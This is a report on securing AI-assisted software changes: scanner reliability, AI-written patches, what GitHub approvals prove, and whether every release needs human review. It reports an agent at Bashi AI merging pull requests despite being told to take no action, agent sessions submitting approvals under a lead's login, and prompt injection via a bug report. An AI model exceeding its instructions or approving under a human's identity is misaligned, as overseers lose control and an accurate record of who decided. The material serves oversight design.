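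An earlier finding should therefore stay open, even after a later clean run, until someone fixes the flaw, shows that the finding is wrong or grants an exception. Once the scanner has reproduced a flaw, the firm can keep the reproduction as an ordinary test, which will normally give the same result every time. Flaws that depend on precise timing are harder to test for because the test may trigger them only occasionally.

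Running the scanner several times can find more flaws, but it also produces more false alarms. OpenAI offers deep scans, which repeat the analysis, for critical systems. If three runs were independent, the scanner in the example would catch nearly all 20 flawed changes and wrongly flag about 140 sound ones, for a precision of 12%. Real runs wouldn't be fully independent.

### What a clean scan means

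In May, the Mythos report on curl stated that it had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities and listed HTTP/2, a method of transferring web data, among the areas it covered. Two weeks later, a researcher at the security company Aisle reported a memory flaw in curl's HTTP/2 code. According to curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026), this was a use-after-free, where a program keeps using memory it has already freed. The flaw affected every version since 7.88.0, so it was present during the scan.

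That flaw was minor and involved a rarely used option, but the upload flaw was also a use-after-free in the HTTP/2 code. Root.cz's *Curl má chybu v nahrávání dat přes HTTP/2, která umožňuje spustit kód* gives the affected versions as 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, so the May scan missed one of the worst curl flaws in years. curl's *CVE-2026-18924* describes a third use-after-free, also minor, that was present at the time. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* reports that the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities of all kinds in 2026 by November.

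A clean scan is still useful evidence. In the example with 1,000 changes, one in 50 is flawed before scanning, compared with about one in 175 of those that have no alarm after validation (5.6 of 980.7). But if the firm releases 100 changes with no alarm, there is about a 44% chance that at least one contains a vulnerability.

Hanne should also check what the scan covered. If it ran out of time before reaching the payment service, the gate should treat the result as missing instead of clean. Misleading text in the code can also fool an AI reviewer.

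### Testing an AI-written fix

A patch from a scanner is new code, and it can be wrong even if the finding is right. In May, Stenberg wrote that AI tools could often suggest a patch, but usually not a complete fix. Some of the patches from November were almost exactly what curl needed. More often, his team had to analyse a long report and write the fix themselves. One finding was backwards, and the suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding described.

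Stenberg doesn't count how many patches failed, so a failure rate can't be calculated from his experience. OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide one in their descriptions of the two products either. In Patch the Planet, a programme that helps open-source projects fix vulnerabilities, OpenAI has security researchers check its models' findings and patches before they reach the developers. In a five-day sprint, the programme found hundreds of issues to review and merged dozens of patches, with more on the way.

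Suppose the coding agent fixes the receipts page by checking the owner before the page opens. The regression test should fail on the old code, to show that it detects the flaw, and pass on the new code. Another test should confirm that customers can still open their own receipts, since a patch that blocked everyone would also pass the first test. Someone should then look for the same mistake elsewhere, because the agent might have protected the web page but left the mobile app's download link open.

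The patch also has to pass the firm's existing tests, a new scan and a review by someone who didn't write or request it. A reproduction from the original finding makes the review easier because Marta can run it herself instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

Sometimes the best fix is to remove a feature. The curl project solved the problem that Aisle reported by dropping support for the rarely used HTTP/2 option, which took the feature away from anyone who still used it. An agent can suggest a fix like this, but the people responsible for the product should decide whether to make it.

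## What a human approval records and proves

When Marta approves the agent's fix for the receipts page, GitHub stores her account name, the commit's ID, the word "approved" and the time. This record doesn't show what she read, whether she ran the test that tries to open a stranger's receipt, or whether it was Marta or an agent using her login who clicked the button. If a customer or an auditor later asks who decided to accept the change, the firm may not be able to answer from this record alone.

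### Five parts of a valid approval

An approval is a recorded decision to accept one exact revision of a change. A valid one has five parts:

| Part | Marta's approval of the receipts fix | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| A person with authority | Marta, who may approve code and didn't write or request this change | An agent or the author accepts the change |
| An exact revision | The ID of the commit she reviewed | Someone adds code after she approves |
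| The evidence seen | The changed lines, the test results and the latest scan | Nobody knows later whether she read the code or only the title |
| A decision | Accept | Someone mistakes a question for consent |
| A time before the action | 14:20, for a merge at 14:35 | Someone adds the approval afterwards to tidy up the record |

GitHub records the revision, the decision and the time. It checks what an account is allowed to do but not who is using it, so the record only partly shows that the reviewer had authority to approve the change. The record doesn't include the evidence behind the decision unless the reviewer writes it down. Hanne could ask for a line such as "Ran the stranger's-receipt test on the old and new code, read all four files, didn't check the mobile app." Marta's note wouldn't prove she did this, but Hanne could compare it with the log of test runs. Hanne would also know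 that the mobile app still needs checking.

An approval can also be genuine but out of date, as Koch (2026) points out in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*. In Koch's design, each approval applies only to one exact version, identified by its hash, and only under the rules in force when the reviewer gave it. It also expires after a set time. If Marta approves a change on Monday and Hanne tightens the rules on Tuesday, Marta's approval is no longer enough, even though the code is the same. The system checks the version, expiry and rules again immediately before the merge or deployment.

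Koch also limits what each kind of evidence can prove. A passing test can't show that a person with authority agreed to a change, and a language model's review can't show that the reviewer was independent of the team. This is a design proposal, and Koch doesn't claim to have shown that it works better in production.

### Permissions, comments and conditions

Permission to run a single command is easy to confuse with approval of a finished change. A coding agent may ask a user whether it can install a package. If the user clicks "allow", they have agreed only to the installation, not to the finished change, which may not exist yet.

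Even with this narrow permission, the software around a model can run something other than what a person approved, and Abdo and Brom cite a classification of six ways this can happen. In their own workflow, the user approves each stage of the work in words, and the agent then updates a status field to record the approval. Because the agent writes this record itself, an auditor would need the original conversation to check it.

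A review comment isn't an approval either. If Marta comments "Looks sensible, but what about the app?", GitHub doesn't count it toward the required approvals.

Conditional acceptance is more dangerous because GitHub does count it as approval. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes two examples at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software, where Manji is the technical lead. On 16 October 2026, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", which was to fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals. Both changes were then merged through Manji's account without the fix, and the engineer later opened a separate pull request to repair one of them.

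GitHub can't enforce a condition written in the text of an approval. Manji advises putting conditions in a request for changes, which stops the merge until the reviewer is satisfied.

### Rules that tie an approval to the code

Suppose Marta approves Joel's pull request at 10:00, and at 10:05 his agent adds a commit that writes customers' card numbers to a log. Marta's approval still counts unless Hanne has turned on a rule that dismisses approvals after new commits.

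At Bashi AI, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals under this rule in less than three weeks, on 84 of 332 pull requests. In 26 cases, someone had added new commits. In 29, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with the main branch, and in 51, someone had rewritten the branch's history so that it no longer contained the approved commit. Reviewers approved 83 of the 84 pull requests again before the merge. One engineer said that approving unchanged code again took "close to zero effort", but a reviewer who gets used to doing so may not notice when the code has changed.

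Many teams "squash" a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into a new one with a new ID. The ID on the main branch will therefore differ from the one Marta approved, even if nobody changed the code. To check the revision afterwards, Hanne should compare the ID Marta approved with the ID of the last commit in the pull request.

Under another rule, someone other than the person who made the latest push must approve it. Without this rule, Marta could add her own code to Joel's pull request and then approve the result, because GitHub lists Joel as the author. The rule may not help if Marta tells Copilot to add the code, because Copilot then makes the push. Manji hadn't tested whether GitHub applies the rule when someone only updates the branch from main.

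Hanne can also require approval from a code owner, a person or team responsible for particular files. A file in the repository lists them:

```
/payments/      @hanne @marta
/.github/       @hanne @marta
```

The second line protects the folder that contains this list and the firm's workflows. Without it, an agent could propose a new list that includes itself, and a reviewer in a hurry might accept the change.

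Manji recommends listing only people as code owners. On GitHub, the permission that lets an agent open pull requests also lets it submit reviews, so Hanne can't take away its ability to approve without also stopping it from opening pull requests. If only people are listed, the agent can still review code, but its approval doesn't satisfy the code-owner rule. The rule fails if an agent uses Hanne's login, because GitHub counts the agent's approval as hers.

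A merge queue deals with changes that work separately but fail together. Suppose Joel renames the function that calculates refunds while Marta writes a new page that uses the old name. Both pull requests pass their tests, but Marta's page breaks after both merge. Abseil's *Continuous Integration*, a chapter from a Google book on software engineering, describes this kind of error as one that appears only when engineers test two submitted changes together. A merge queue puts approved changes in order and tests each one with those ahead of it before adding it to main.

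The queue makes sure that the test results apply to the code customers will eventually use, but it doesn't make sure that the approvals do. Marta approved Joel's change and Joel approved hers, but they may not have read the two changes combined. This is acceptable for most changes, but if two changes affect the refund rules, Hanne should ask someone to review them together.

By default, GitHub's own agent, Copilot, can't mark its draft pull requests as ready for review, and a person must review and merge them. Copilot's workflows normally wait until someone clicks "Approve and run workflows", which only gives permission to run jobs. Marta can click it to get test results and then reject the change.

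Under these defaults, the merge may be the only step that GitHub's rules reserve for a person, because Copilot's reviewer can now submit an approval that counts. A click on the merge button shows that an account started the merge, but not that anyone examined the code.

### Where to put the gate

A company can ask for a decision before the agent runs a command, before a change merges or before a new version goes live.

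| Gate | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Before a command | An upload or a deletion | Whether the finished change is any good |
| Before the merge | A bad change, while it is still separate | What the agent did along the way, and faults that only appear in combination |
| Before deployment | The exact version that customers would get | Flaws buried among many changes, and code that colleagues have already built on |

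A merge gate would not have stopped the leak of the refund rules, because the agent uploaded the file before anyone reviewed a change. A command gate could have stopped it if Joel had read the request before clicking "allow". The command gate would not have helped with the flawed receipts page, because no single command was suspicious.

The merge gate comes under the most pressure when many agents are producing code. Danjou's *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing* describes how Yegge, a programmer, runs about forty agents on an online game. They produce roughly 175 commits a day, but his build takes half an hour, so testing one commit at a time would allow only 48 a day. Yegge tried testing in batches of ten, but his queue still grew to 166 changes, so he stopped testing before the merge. He now merges 120 to 150 commits at once and tells agents to repair whatever breaks.

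Danjou accepts the arithmetic but objects that by the time a test fails, the agents that wrote the code have finished, and nobody knows what each was trying to do. Saved session traces would preserve some of this information. Danjou sells merge queues, and admits that nobody has yet built the faster queue he recommends.

Anthropic has made a similar change on a much larger scale. Its merges rose from an average of about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, or roughly one every three seconds, according to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*. Anthropic says source control had become its biggest development bottleneck, and it replaced Git with an in-house system called Scion.

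A merge queue that locks the whole repository for each merge doesn't work at this speed. Anthropic therefore runs most of its automated tests between merge and deployment, and Claude fixes the resulting conflicts. This is reasonable if nothing reaches customers until the tests have passed, but main can contain broken code for a while.

When tests run after a merge, the merge approval can't show that the reviewer relied on their results. Manji's solution is to collect the evidence at the new gate, so the deployment record would need to list the version, the tests it passed and the person or rule that allowed it to go live. The published accounts of Scion don't specify who or what makes that decision at Anthropic.

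Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* quotes Anthropic as saying that members of the seven-person team behind Scion review every change to that system, but "examine the intent of the change" instead of reading each line. This covers one team and one system, so it doesn't show how people review the company's other merges. An approval of intent can be valid, as long as the record doesn't suggest that the reviewer read every line.

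Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) reports that in a two-week sprint, Anthropic's engineers approved each of more than 3,000 changes Claude had written. The team says none of them caused an incident for customers. The engineers averaged more than 210 approvals a day, but the report doesn't say how many engineers there were or what they looked at, so readers can't tell how much attention each change received.

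The engineers also put risky changes behind feature flags, which turn new code on or off without another release, and enabled the riskiest ones for employees first. This adds a gate after deployment, because the code can be on the servers while customers still use the old version.

Companies can also test at more than one point. Slack used to run most of its tests before the merge, on a version that already included the main branch, and then ran a final set afterwards to check basic functions such as sending a message. The ticket firm makes few enough changes to do the same.

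### Bashi AI: approvals through the lead's account

Every rule about approvals assumes that Marta herself took the actions recorded under her account. Manji's study tests this assumption at Bashi AI, a company that handles borrowers' confidential financial documents. Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an independent examination of a company's security controls, and wanted to show future clients who had approved each change.

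Manji and two engineers wrote and reviewed the company's code. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once. Some wrote code, one tracked the work and ran the merges, and another reviewed colleagues' pull requests and relayed approvals. None of the sessions had its own GitHub account. They used Manji's login, which had permission to approve changes, merge them and alter the branch protection rules.

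Manji studied all 786 pull requests the company merged into its product repository between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Of these, 657 (84%) had some connection with an agent. An explicit marker, such as an agent's name on a commit, showed this connection for 229. Manji inferred it for the other 428 because they came from the lead's account, and transcripts confirmed that an agent had opened 330 of the 342 he could check.

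To find out who submitted the approvals, Manji searched about 2,240 saved session files for commands that approve or merge a pull request. He matched each command to the event that followed on GitHub, allowing ten minutes for a direct command and four hours for a script that waited for tests. A hand check of 30 random matches found one error. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the search reached back only to 14 September, but this covered the whole time the team worked under the approval rule.

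From 28 September, the lead's account approved 86 pull requests by colleagues. An agent session submitted each approval, mostly through a script that first checked whether all tests had passed on the exact revision being approved.

From 3 October, the company enforced its rule without interruption, and every merge into main by anyone other than an automatic updating tool had an approval from an account that wasn't the author's. There were 263 such merges:

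| Whose account gave the approval | Who opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The lead's account | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| Only the lead's, through an agent | An engineer's account, with an agent marker | 57 |
| Only the lead's, through an agent | An engineer's account, without a marker | 14 |

The last two rows total 71 merges, or 27%. On GitHub, each looks like one colleague checking another's work. In at least 57 of them, an agent helped with the change and another agent submitted the only approval.

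A human may still have decided on some or all of the 71 changes. Manji had personally decided on some of the approvals and told a session to submit them, and had left others to sessions whose job was to look for problems. He kept no record of which was which, so the number of changes merged without a human decision could be anywhere from 0 to 71, and nobody can now find out.

The other 192 don't prove human review either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so he couldn't check whether agents had submitted their approvals too.

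### What the engineers said they reviewed

Manji asked the two engineers five questions on 18 October. One gave 3 out of 5 to the statement that they read and understood every changed line, and the other gave it 4. They gave 2 and 3 for knowing whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a pull request.

The first engineer also used agents to review code. The agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer checked their findings, read the final text and decided whether to post it. A human made the decision, but on narrower evidence than the word "approved" suggests, because the engineer might have had no reason to look for a flaw the agents missed. Both engineers said review was most useful when they compared a change with something outside it, such as real data or extreme values.

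Another episode shows that an instruction to an agent can't replace an enforced approval rule. On 19 August, before the company enforced its rule, an agent session started a second agent for research and explicitly told it to report its results and take no action. The research agent merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The company learned of this from a routine query, not from the agent's report.

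The later gate would have blocked a merge that had no approval. It wouldn't stop an agent from merging an approved change against its instructions, because the lead's account allows the merge. Between 21 September and 8 October, the company wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents. A technical mechanism fully enforced only three of them and partly enforced seven. The other 35 were text that an agent might not receive or follow.

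The study covers one company with three engineers, so it can't show how common the problem is elsewhere. Its strictest period lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with Claude's help. He also manages the two people who answered the survey. The transcripts are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the matching. But Manji was reporting a weakness in his own company's controls, and any company whose agents use people's logins could have the same weakness.

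Manji recommends giving agents their own identities and accepting approvals only from identities that no agent can use. Asking the agent to record who made the decision wouldn't be enough, because it could write the wrong name. At the ticket firm, Marta could approve changes from a browser that her agent can't control, while the agent uses its own token. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI hadn't yet made this change.

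### Who executes and who decides

Public repositories also show the difference between performing a merge and deciding on it. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) examined 29,585 pull requests involving five companies' coding tools, mostly from mid-2025. For each one, they recorded which account made the first commit and which merged the result. With Cursor, Devin and Copilot, agents started at least 96% of pull requests, but people's accounts performed almost all the merges.

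Automated accounts performed only 54 merges, about 0.24% of the total. A person had reviewed the change first in 33 of them, so the bot was probably carrying out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person may have set a rule to merge automatically after the tests passed. GitHub's logs record which account executed the merge, but not who made the decision or wrote the rule.

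Chung and Hassan treat those 21 cases as an upper limit on merges that agents decided for themselves, but the limit applies only to agents with recognisable accounts, so the real number could be higher. They identified agents by GitHub's "bot" label or by words such as "copilot" in the account name. They would probably have classified the lead's account at Bashi AI as human, although agent sessions issued the command for at least 262 of its 317 merges.

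They also separate endorsement from accountability. Endorsement means clearly accepting a particular change, while accountability means being responsible for the code afterwards. A team can be accountable for a change that nobody endorsed. Among pull requests from OpenAI's tools, 76.5% had no recorded review phase, though this may partly reflect the rules of the repositories where people used the tools. When there was a review, the data showed the same kind of event for a 30-second glance as for an hour of careful reading.

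### What SOC 2 and PCI DSS ask for

SOC 2's change management criterion, CC8.1, calls for a company to authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. According to Manji, it doesn't require two people to review each change. Bashi AI chose approval by a second person as its evidence, so it has to show that this control works as described.

By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production, where Manji expects an auditor to look. No auditor had assessed his evidence, but he expects one to read the approvals for those merges as his own decisions. He proposes disclosing that agents submitted the approvals and recording which person made each decision.

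CC8.1 also provides for emergencies. If the payment service fails at night, Marta may have to release a fix before anyone can review it. The firm can ask Hanne to review it the next morning, under a written emergency procedure. Her review is still useful, but it can't count as approval for the release, and the record should show that it came afterward.

The ticket firm charges cards, so it also has to consider the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card companies require businesses to follow when they handle card data. Under Requirement 6.2.3 of version 4.0.1, a business must review its custom software for vulnerabilities before release and fix any it finds. The review can be manual, automated or both.

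Manual reviews must also meet requirement 6.2.3.1. The reviewer must be someone other than the code's author and must know about code-review techniques and secure coding. Management must also review and approve the change before release. An ordinary GitHub approval can show that the reviewer and author used different accounts, but not that the reviewer had the required knowledge or that a manager approved the change.

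For the payment service, Hanne should therefore keep a record of Marta's training in secure coding and name the manager who approves releases. If an agent wrote the code, the person who requested it should count as an author for this review too.

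## Whether every release needs a human approver

Until now, Marta, Joel and Hanne have approved every change at the ticket firm. As the coding agent produces more changes, the firm could release some after automated checks alone, as a few companies already do.

The case for a human approver on every release has four premises:

1. Someone must answer for each release.
2. Nobody can answer for a release without deciding on it beforehand.
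3. Human reviewers catch harm that automated checks miss.
4. People can review releases as fast as the company produces them.

The premises about responsibility are partly a matter of judgement, but researchers can test how much harm people catch and how fast they work. Most of the evidence concerns single changes before they merge, so it applies most directly to companies that release automatically after each merge.

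### Who answers for a release

Someone at the ticket firm has to answer for each release, but the firm can arrange this by giving every service an owner, who doesn't have to approve each release. If a release exposes customers' receipts, the firm has to apologise and may have to pay compensation, whoever approved the release and even if nobody did. But the firm can only investigate and correct the mistake through its employees, and if none of them is responsible for the payment service, each may assume that someone else is checking it.

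A person can also approve releases in advance by writing a rule. For example, Hanne could decide in March that changes to help page text may go out once the automated checks pass. If one of those changes causes trouble in September, she can answer for it because she chose the rule.

A defender of universal approval would reply that Hanne never saw the September change. She may have been thinking of spelling corrections, while the agent, following an instruction hidden in a bug report, replaced the refund hotline with a fraudster's number. This is a good argument against broad rules, but a much weaker one against a rule that permits only changes Hanne could have predicted, such as replacing a misspelled word with one from a dictionary. To answer for a release, a person must make a decision beforehand, but that decision can cover a narrow class of changes.

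### What human reviewers catch

People miss many vulnerabilities when they review code. *Less is More* (2022) reports an experiment in which about 150 developers reviewed code containing two vulnerabilities. Only 37% found one and 53% found the other, and about four in ten found neither. Developers told to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. One developer who wasn't told this admitted to concentrating on structure and readability instead.

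*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes a similar experiment, in which several developers missed a well-known and easily detected vulnerability. When the researchers told other developers that the code contained a vulnerability, many found it. Nobody can give Marta that hint about a real change, but Hanne can tell her to look for security problems.

These results are a good reason not to rely on one reviewer, but they don't refute the premise. A reviewer who finds 37% of the flaws of a certain kind is still useful if the automated checks find none of them. Manji describes a change at Bashi AI that was built by an agent and passed its automated tests, but when an engineer ran one of the tests five times on their own machine, it failed three times. The team fixed the problem before the merge. In the last few weeks of the study, reviewers there requested changes on 18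 of 344 pull requests, or about 5%.

What matters is how much a person adds to the automated checks. Let `q` be the chance that a change is harmful even though it passed those checks, `h` the chance that a reviewer then stops it, `L` the average loss if nobody does and `c` the cost of the review. As a way of preventing losses, human approval is worthwhile when:

`q × h × L > c`

A study that measures only how many flaws people find can't establish `h`, because automated checks might have found the same ones.

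### Approving by habit

The best available measurement of `h` comes from permission prompts, which ask a user to allow or refuse a single command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced a permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The researchers gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user.

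| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so `h` was about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

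The testers also became less careful. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Nearly all the commands may be safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People seem to pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a long series of small ones.

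Anthropic published this study to justify a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Reading a command also differs from reviewing a finished change, which comes with test results and an explanation. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

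Smaller studies describe the same habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. Only three of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

Better prompts would solve only part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could do almost anything.

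### Whether people can keep up

The most detailed evidence about the pace of review comes from one software company, whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compares each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI tools, and subtracts changes that also affected colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

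The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. The study's main estimate, which removes company-wide changes in each month, is that AI multiplied output by about 1.46.

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much work. The company moved much of the reviewing to AI:

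| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

Human review declined across the company, but no more for changes with an AI label than for others. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those with the label were about as likely to get a human review as those without it. The labeled changes also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

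These figures show that people at this company didn't keep up, but not that they couldn't have. Each developer produces 44.3 pull requests a month, or about two per working day, so if they shared the reviewing equally, each would also review about two a day. At 15 minutes per review, that would take half an hour. Fifteen minutes is a reasonable guess because the median change was 61 lines long, although some changes would take much longer. According to Manji, an engineer's account at Bashi AI gave a median of 6.5 approvals on days when it approved anything.

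At Anthropic's 30,000 merges a day, the same 15 minutes per merge would take 7,500 hours a day, the full-time work of about 940 people. Defenders of universal approval can reply that a company should merge its agents' code only as fast as people can check it, but that would also delay security fixes. The premise is true for the ticket firm and probably for many ordinary companies, but false for a company that wants to merge at Anthropic's rate.

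*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public GitHub projects that at least 100 users had starred. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents and 16% had some human involvement.

Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if nobody commented, so a person may have read and approved some of the 61% without commenting. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, human involvement was almost equal, at 30.1% for agents' pull requests and 30.8% for people's. However, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% of those on people's.

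Other studies disagree about whether AI-written code gets less human attention:

- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes without signs of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI changes. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the figures by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the changes than on whether they used AI.
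- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people made with AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review.
- *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review.

All of these count reviews or comments, so they can't show how many flaws the reviewers caught.

### Why a flat revert rate does not measure security

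At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. They should have risen if dropping human review had let many more bad changes through. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call "essentially flat". They conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but warn that neither measure covers all defects or incidents.

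Security flaws are especially unlikely to affect the revert rate because developers only revert a change when they notice a problem. The flawed receipts page works correctly for customers who open their own receipts, so nobody has a reason to undo it until someone reads a stranger's receipt. That could take years, as it did with some of the flaws in curl. When the team does find out, it will probably fix the page instead of reverting it, because customers still need their receipts. The researchers also looked for follow-up fixes, but only within 14 days of a merge.

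The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts increases. With typical AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer were 1.4 times as high as before and pull requests were 1.8 times as high, so the revert rate fell by about 22%.

Vulnerabilities are also too rare to change the revert rate much. Suppose the ticket firm makes 1,000 changes and reverts 20. With human review, two of the changes contain a vulnerability, and without it, four do. The risk has doubled, but if nobody notices the extra two flaws, the revert rate stays at 2%. Even if the team found and reverted both, the rate would only rise to 2.2%, and a count of 20 often varies by four or five by chance.

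A better test would be to plant known vulnerabilities and compare how many get through with and without human review. Security specialists could also examine random samples of real changes from both groups.

### Reserving people for risky code

The strongest argument for using human approval selectively is that requiring it for every release can make the riskiest code less safe. Suppose Marta has five hours a week to review 100 changes, ten of which affect the payment service. She can spend half an hour on each of those ten if she reviews nothing else, but only three minutes on each if she reviews all 100 equally. Finding a flaw like the one in the receipts page may take ten minutes, so she could miss it in a three-minute review.

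Clinton says Anthropic sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. Some entire codebases still require human approval. The company logs the reasoning behind each automated approval, and people check a sample. Before anyone writes code for a new project, the team may approve its own security review if Claude judges the launch to be low-risk.

Two members of Anthropic's Claude Code team said in July that an AI reviewer examines every pull request (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). Code owners must also approve changes to the core of the product and to other important parts, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. The AI's review can be enough for what the team calls the "outer layers".

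The team took more than six months to reach this point. It started by requiring human review of everything, then dropped the requirement for particular files once the AI reviewer was catching all the issues in them. After an incident, the team adds the pull request that caused it to a set of test cases, which it uses to check that later versions of the reviewer don't get worse. This is a sensible way to build trust, but the team can only count issues that someone has found, so a vulnerability that both people and the AI missed wouldn't lower the AI's score.

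Clinton reports that at Intercom, which automatically approves 19% of its pull requests, deployments doubled while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%. This suggests that a service can stay reliable when some changes are approved automatically. But the figures are second-hand and have no comparison group, so they can't show that automatic approval caused the improvement. Like reverts, downtime is a poor measure of vulnerabilities, since an attacker can steal receipts without interrupting the service.

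The hardest part is sorting changes correctly by risk. A pull request with a harmless title might also edit the release file, and an attacker will try to make a harmful change look low-risk. Hanne should sort changes by the files they edit and by what the affected code can access. If the help pages run in the same program as the payment service, with the same credentials, a harmful change to their code could be as dangerous as a change to payments. The coding agent shouldn't be able to choose or alter the risk level of its own change.

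### Replacing human inspection with agents

Monperrus (2026) goes much further in *The End of Code Review*, arguing that agents can already serve every purpose of code review, from finding defects to sharing knowledge among colleagues, faster and more cheaply than people.

He thinks the usual compromise, where an agent writes the code and a person must approve it, is a dead end. A model can write hundreds of plausible lines that contain a subtle error. The reviewer sees that the code looks right and the tests pass, and approves it because a real inspection would take too much effort. The company gets a false sense of security, and the review queue grows as the agents get faster. An agent reviewer can consider the full files, tests and code history together, and it doesn't get tired.

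Monperrus proposes that several independent agents review each change and be required to agree. The agents would call in a person if they were uncertain or if the risk crossed a set threshold. This could save considerable time, since developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, according to research he cites.

The decline in written comments at the company that He and colleagues studied fits his prediction, as does the behaviour of Anthropic's testers, but his own paper contains no new experiment. Much of his evidence comes from SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix problems that users have already reported, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported. For his claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code, he cites a 2015 paper, published before coding agents existed. He also calls agents' reviews deterministic, although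 an AI reviewer can return different findings on the same code.

Monperrus addresses several objections himself. He suggests using models that specialise in security to reduce the risk that the writer and the reviewer have the same blind spots. Requiring several agents to agree still adds little protection if they tend to make the same mistakes. He concedes that prompt injection has no complete defence and that human reviewers don't have this weakness.

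Monperrus would also keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable. His conclusion adds changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent can access. With these exceptions, his proposal is close to Anthropic's practice. The main remaining difference is that Anthropic decides in advance which code needs human approval, whereas Monperrus would also rely on agents to report their own uncertainty, which would not catch errors an agent is confident about.

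### How practice changed in 2026

According to Manji, Anthropic in March described review agents that commented on nearly every internal pull request but didn't approve any. By May, OpenAI was letting a second model approve some of Codex's requests, but only for single actions, not finished changes.

By July, the Claude Code team was accepting some changes on the AI reviewer's judgement alone, and by August Clinton had described automated approval as a normal part of Anthropic's process. According to the July account, the team had been working toward this for over six months, so Anthropic was probably already preparing for automated approval when it published the March description. In August, Anthropic also made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans.

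On 1 September, GitHub released Copilot's approval feature as a public preview. In every review, Copilot now also assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve, but only an actual approval counts toward the required number of approvals. New commits cancel Copilot's approval just as they would cancel a person's.

Because the feature is off by default and administrators can limit it to certain file paths, Hanne could let Copilot approve changes only in the help pages folder. GitHub's announcement gives no figures on how often Copilot approves a flawed change, so Hanne would have to test this herself.

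### Three changes at the ticket firm

The three positions lead to different rules for some changes but not for others:

| Change | A person approves everything | People approve risky code | Agents approve by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction on a help page | Marta approves | Automated checks are enough | Agents approve |
| Update to an outside package | Marta approves | Depends on what the package can reach | Agents approve unless they are uncertain or the risk is high |
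| New rule for authorising payments | Hanne approves | Hanne approves | Hanne approves because the risk is high |

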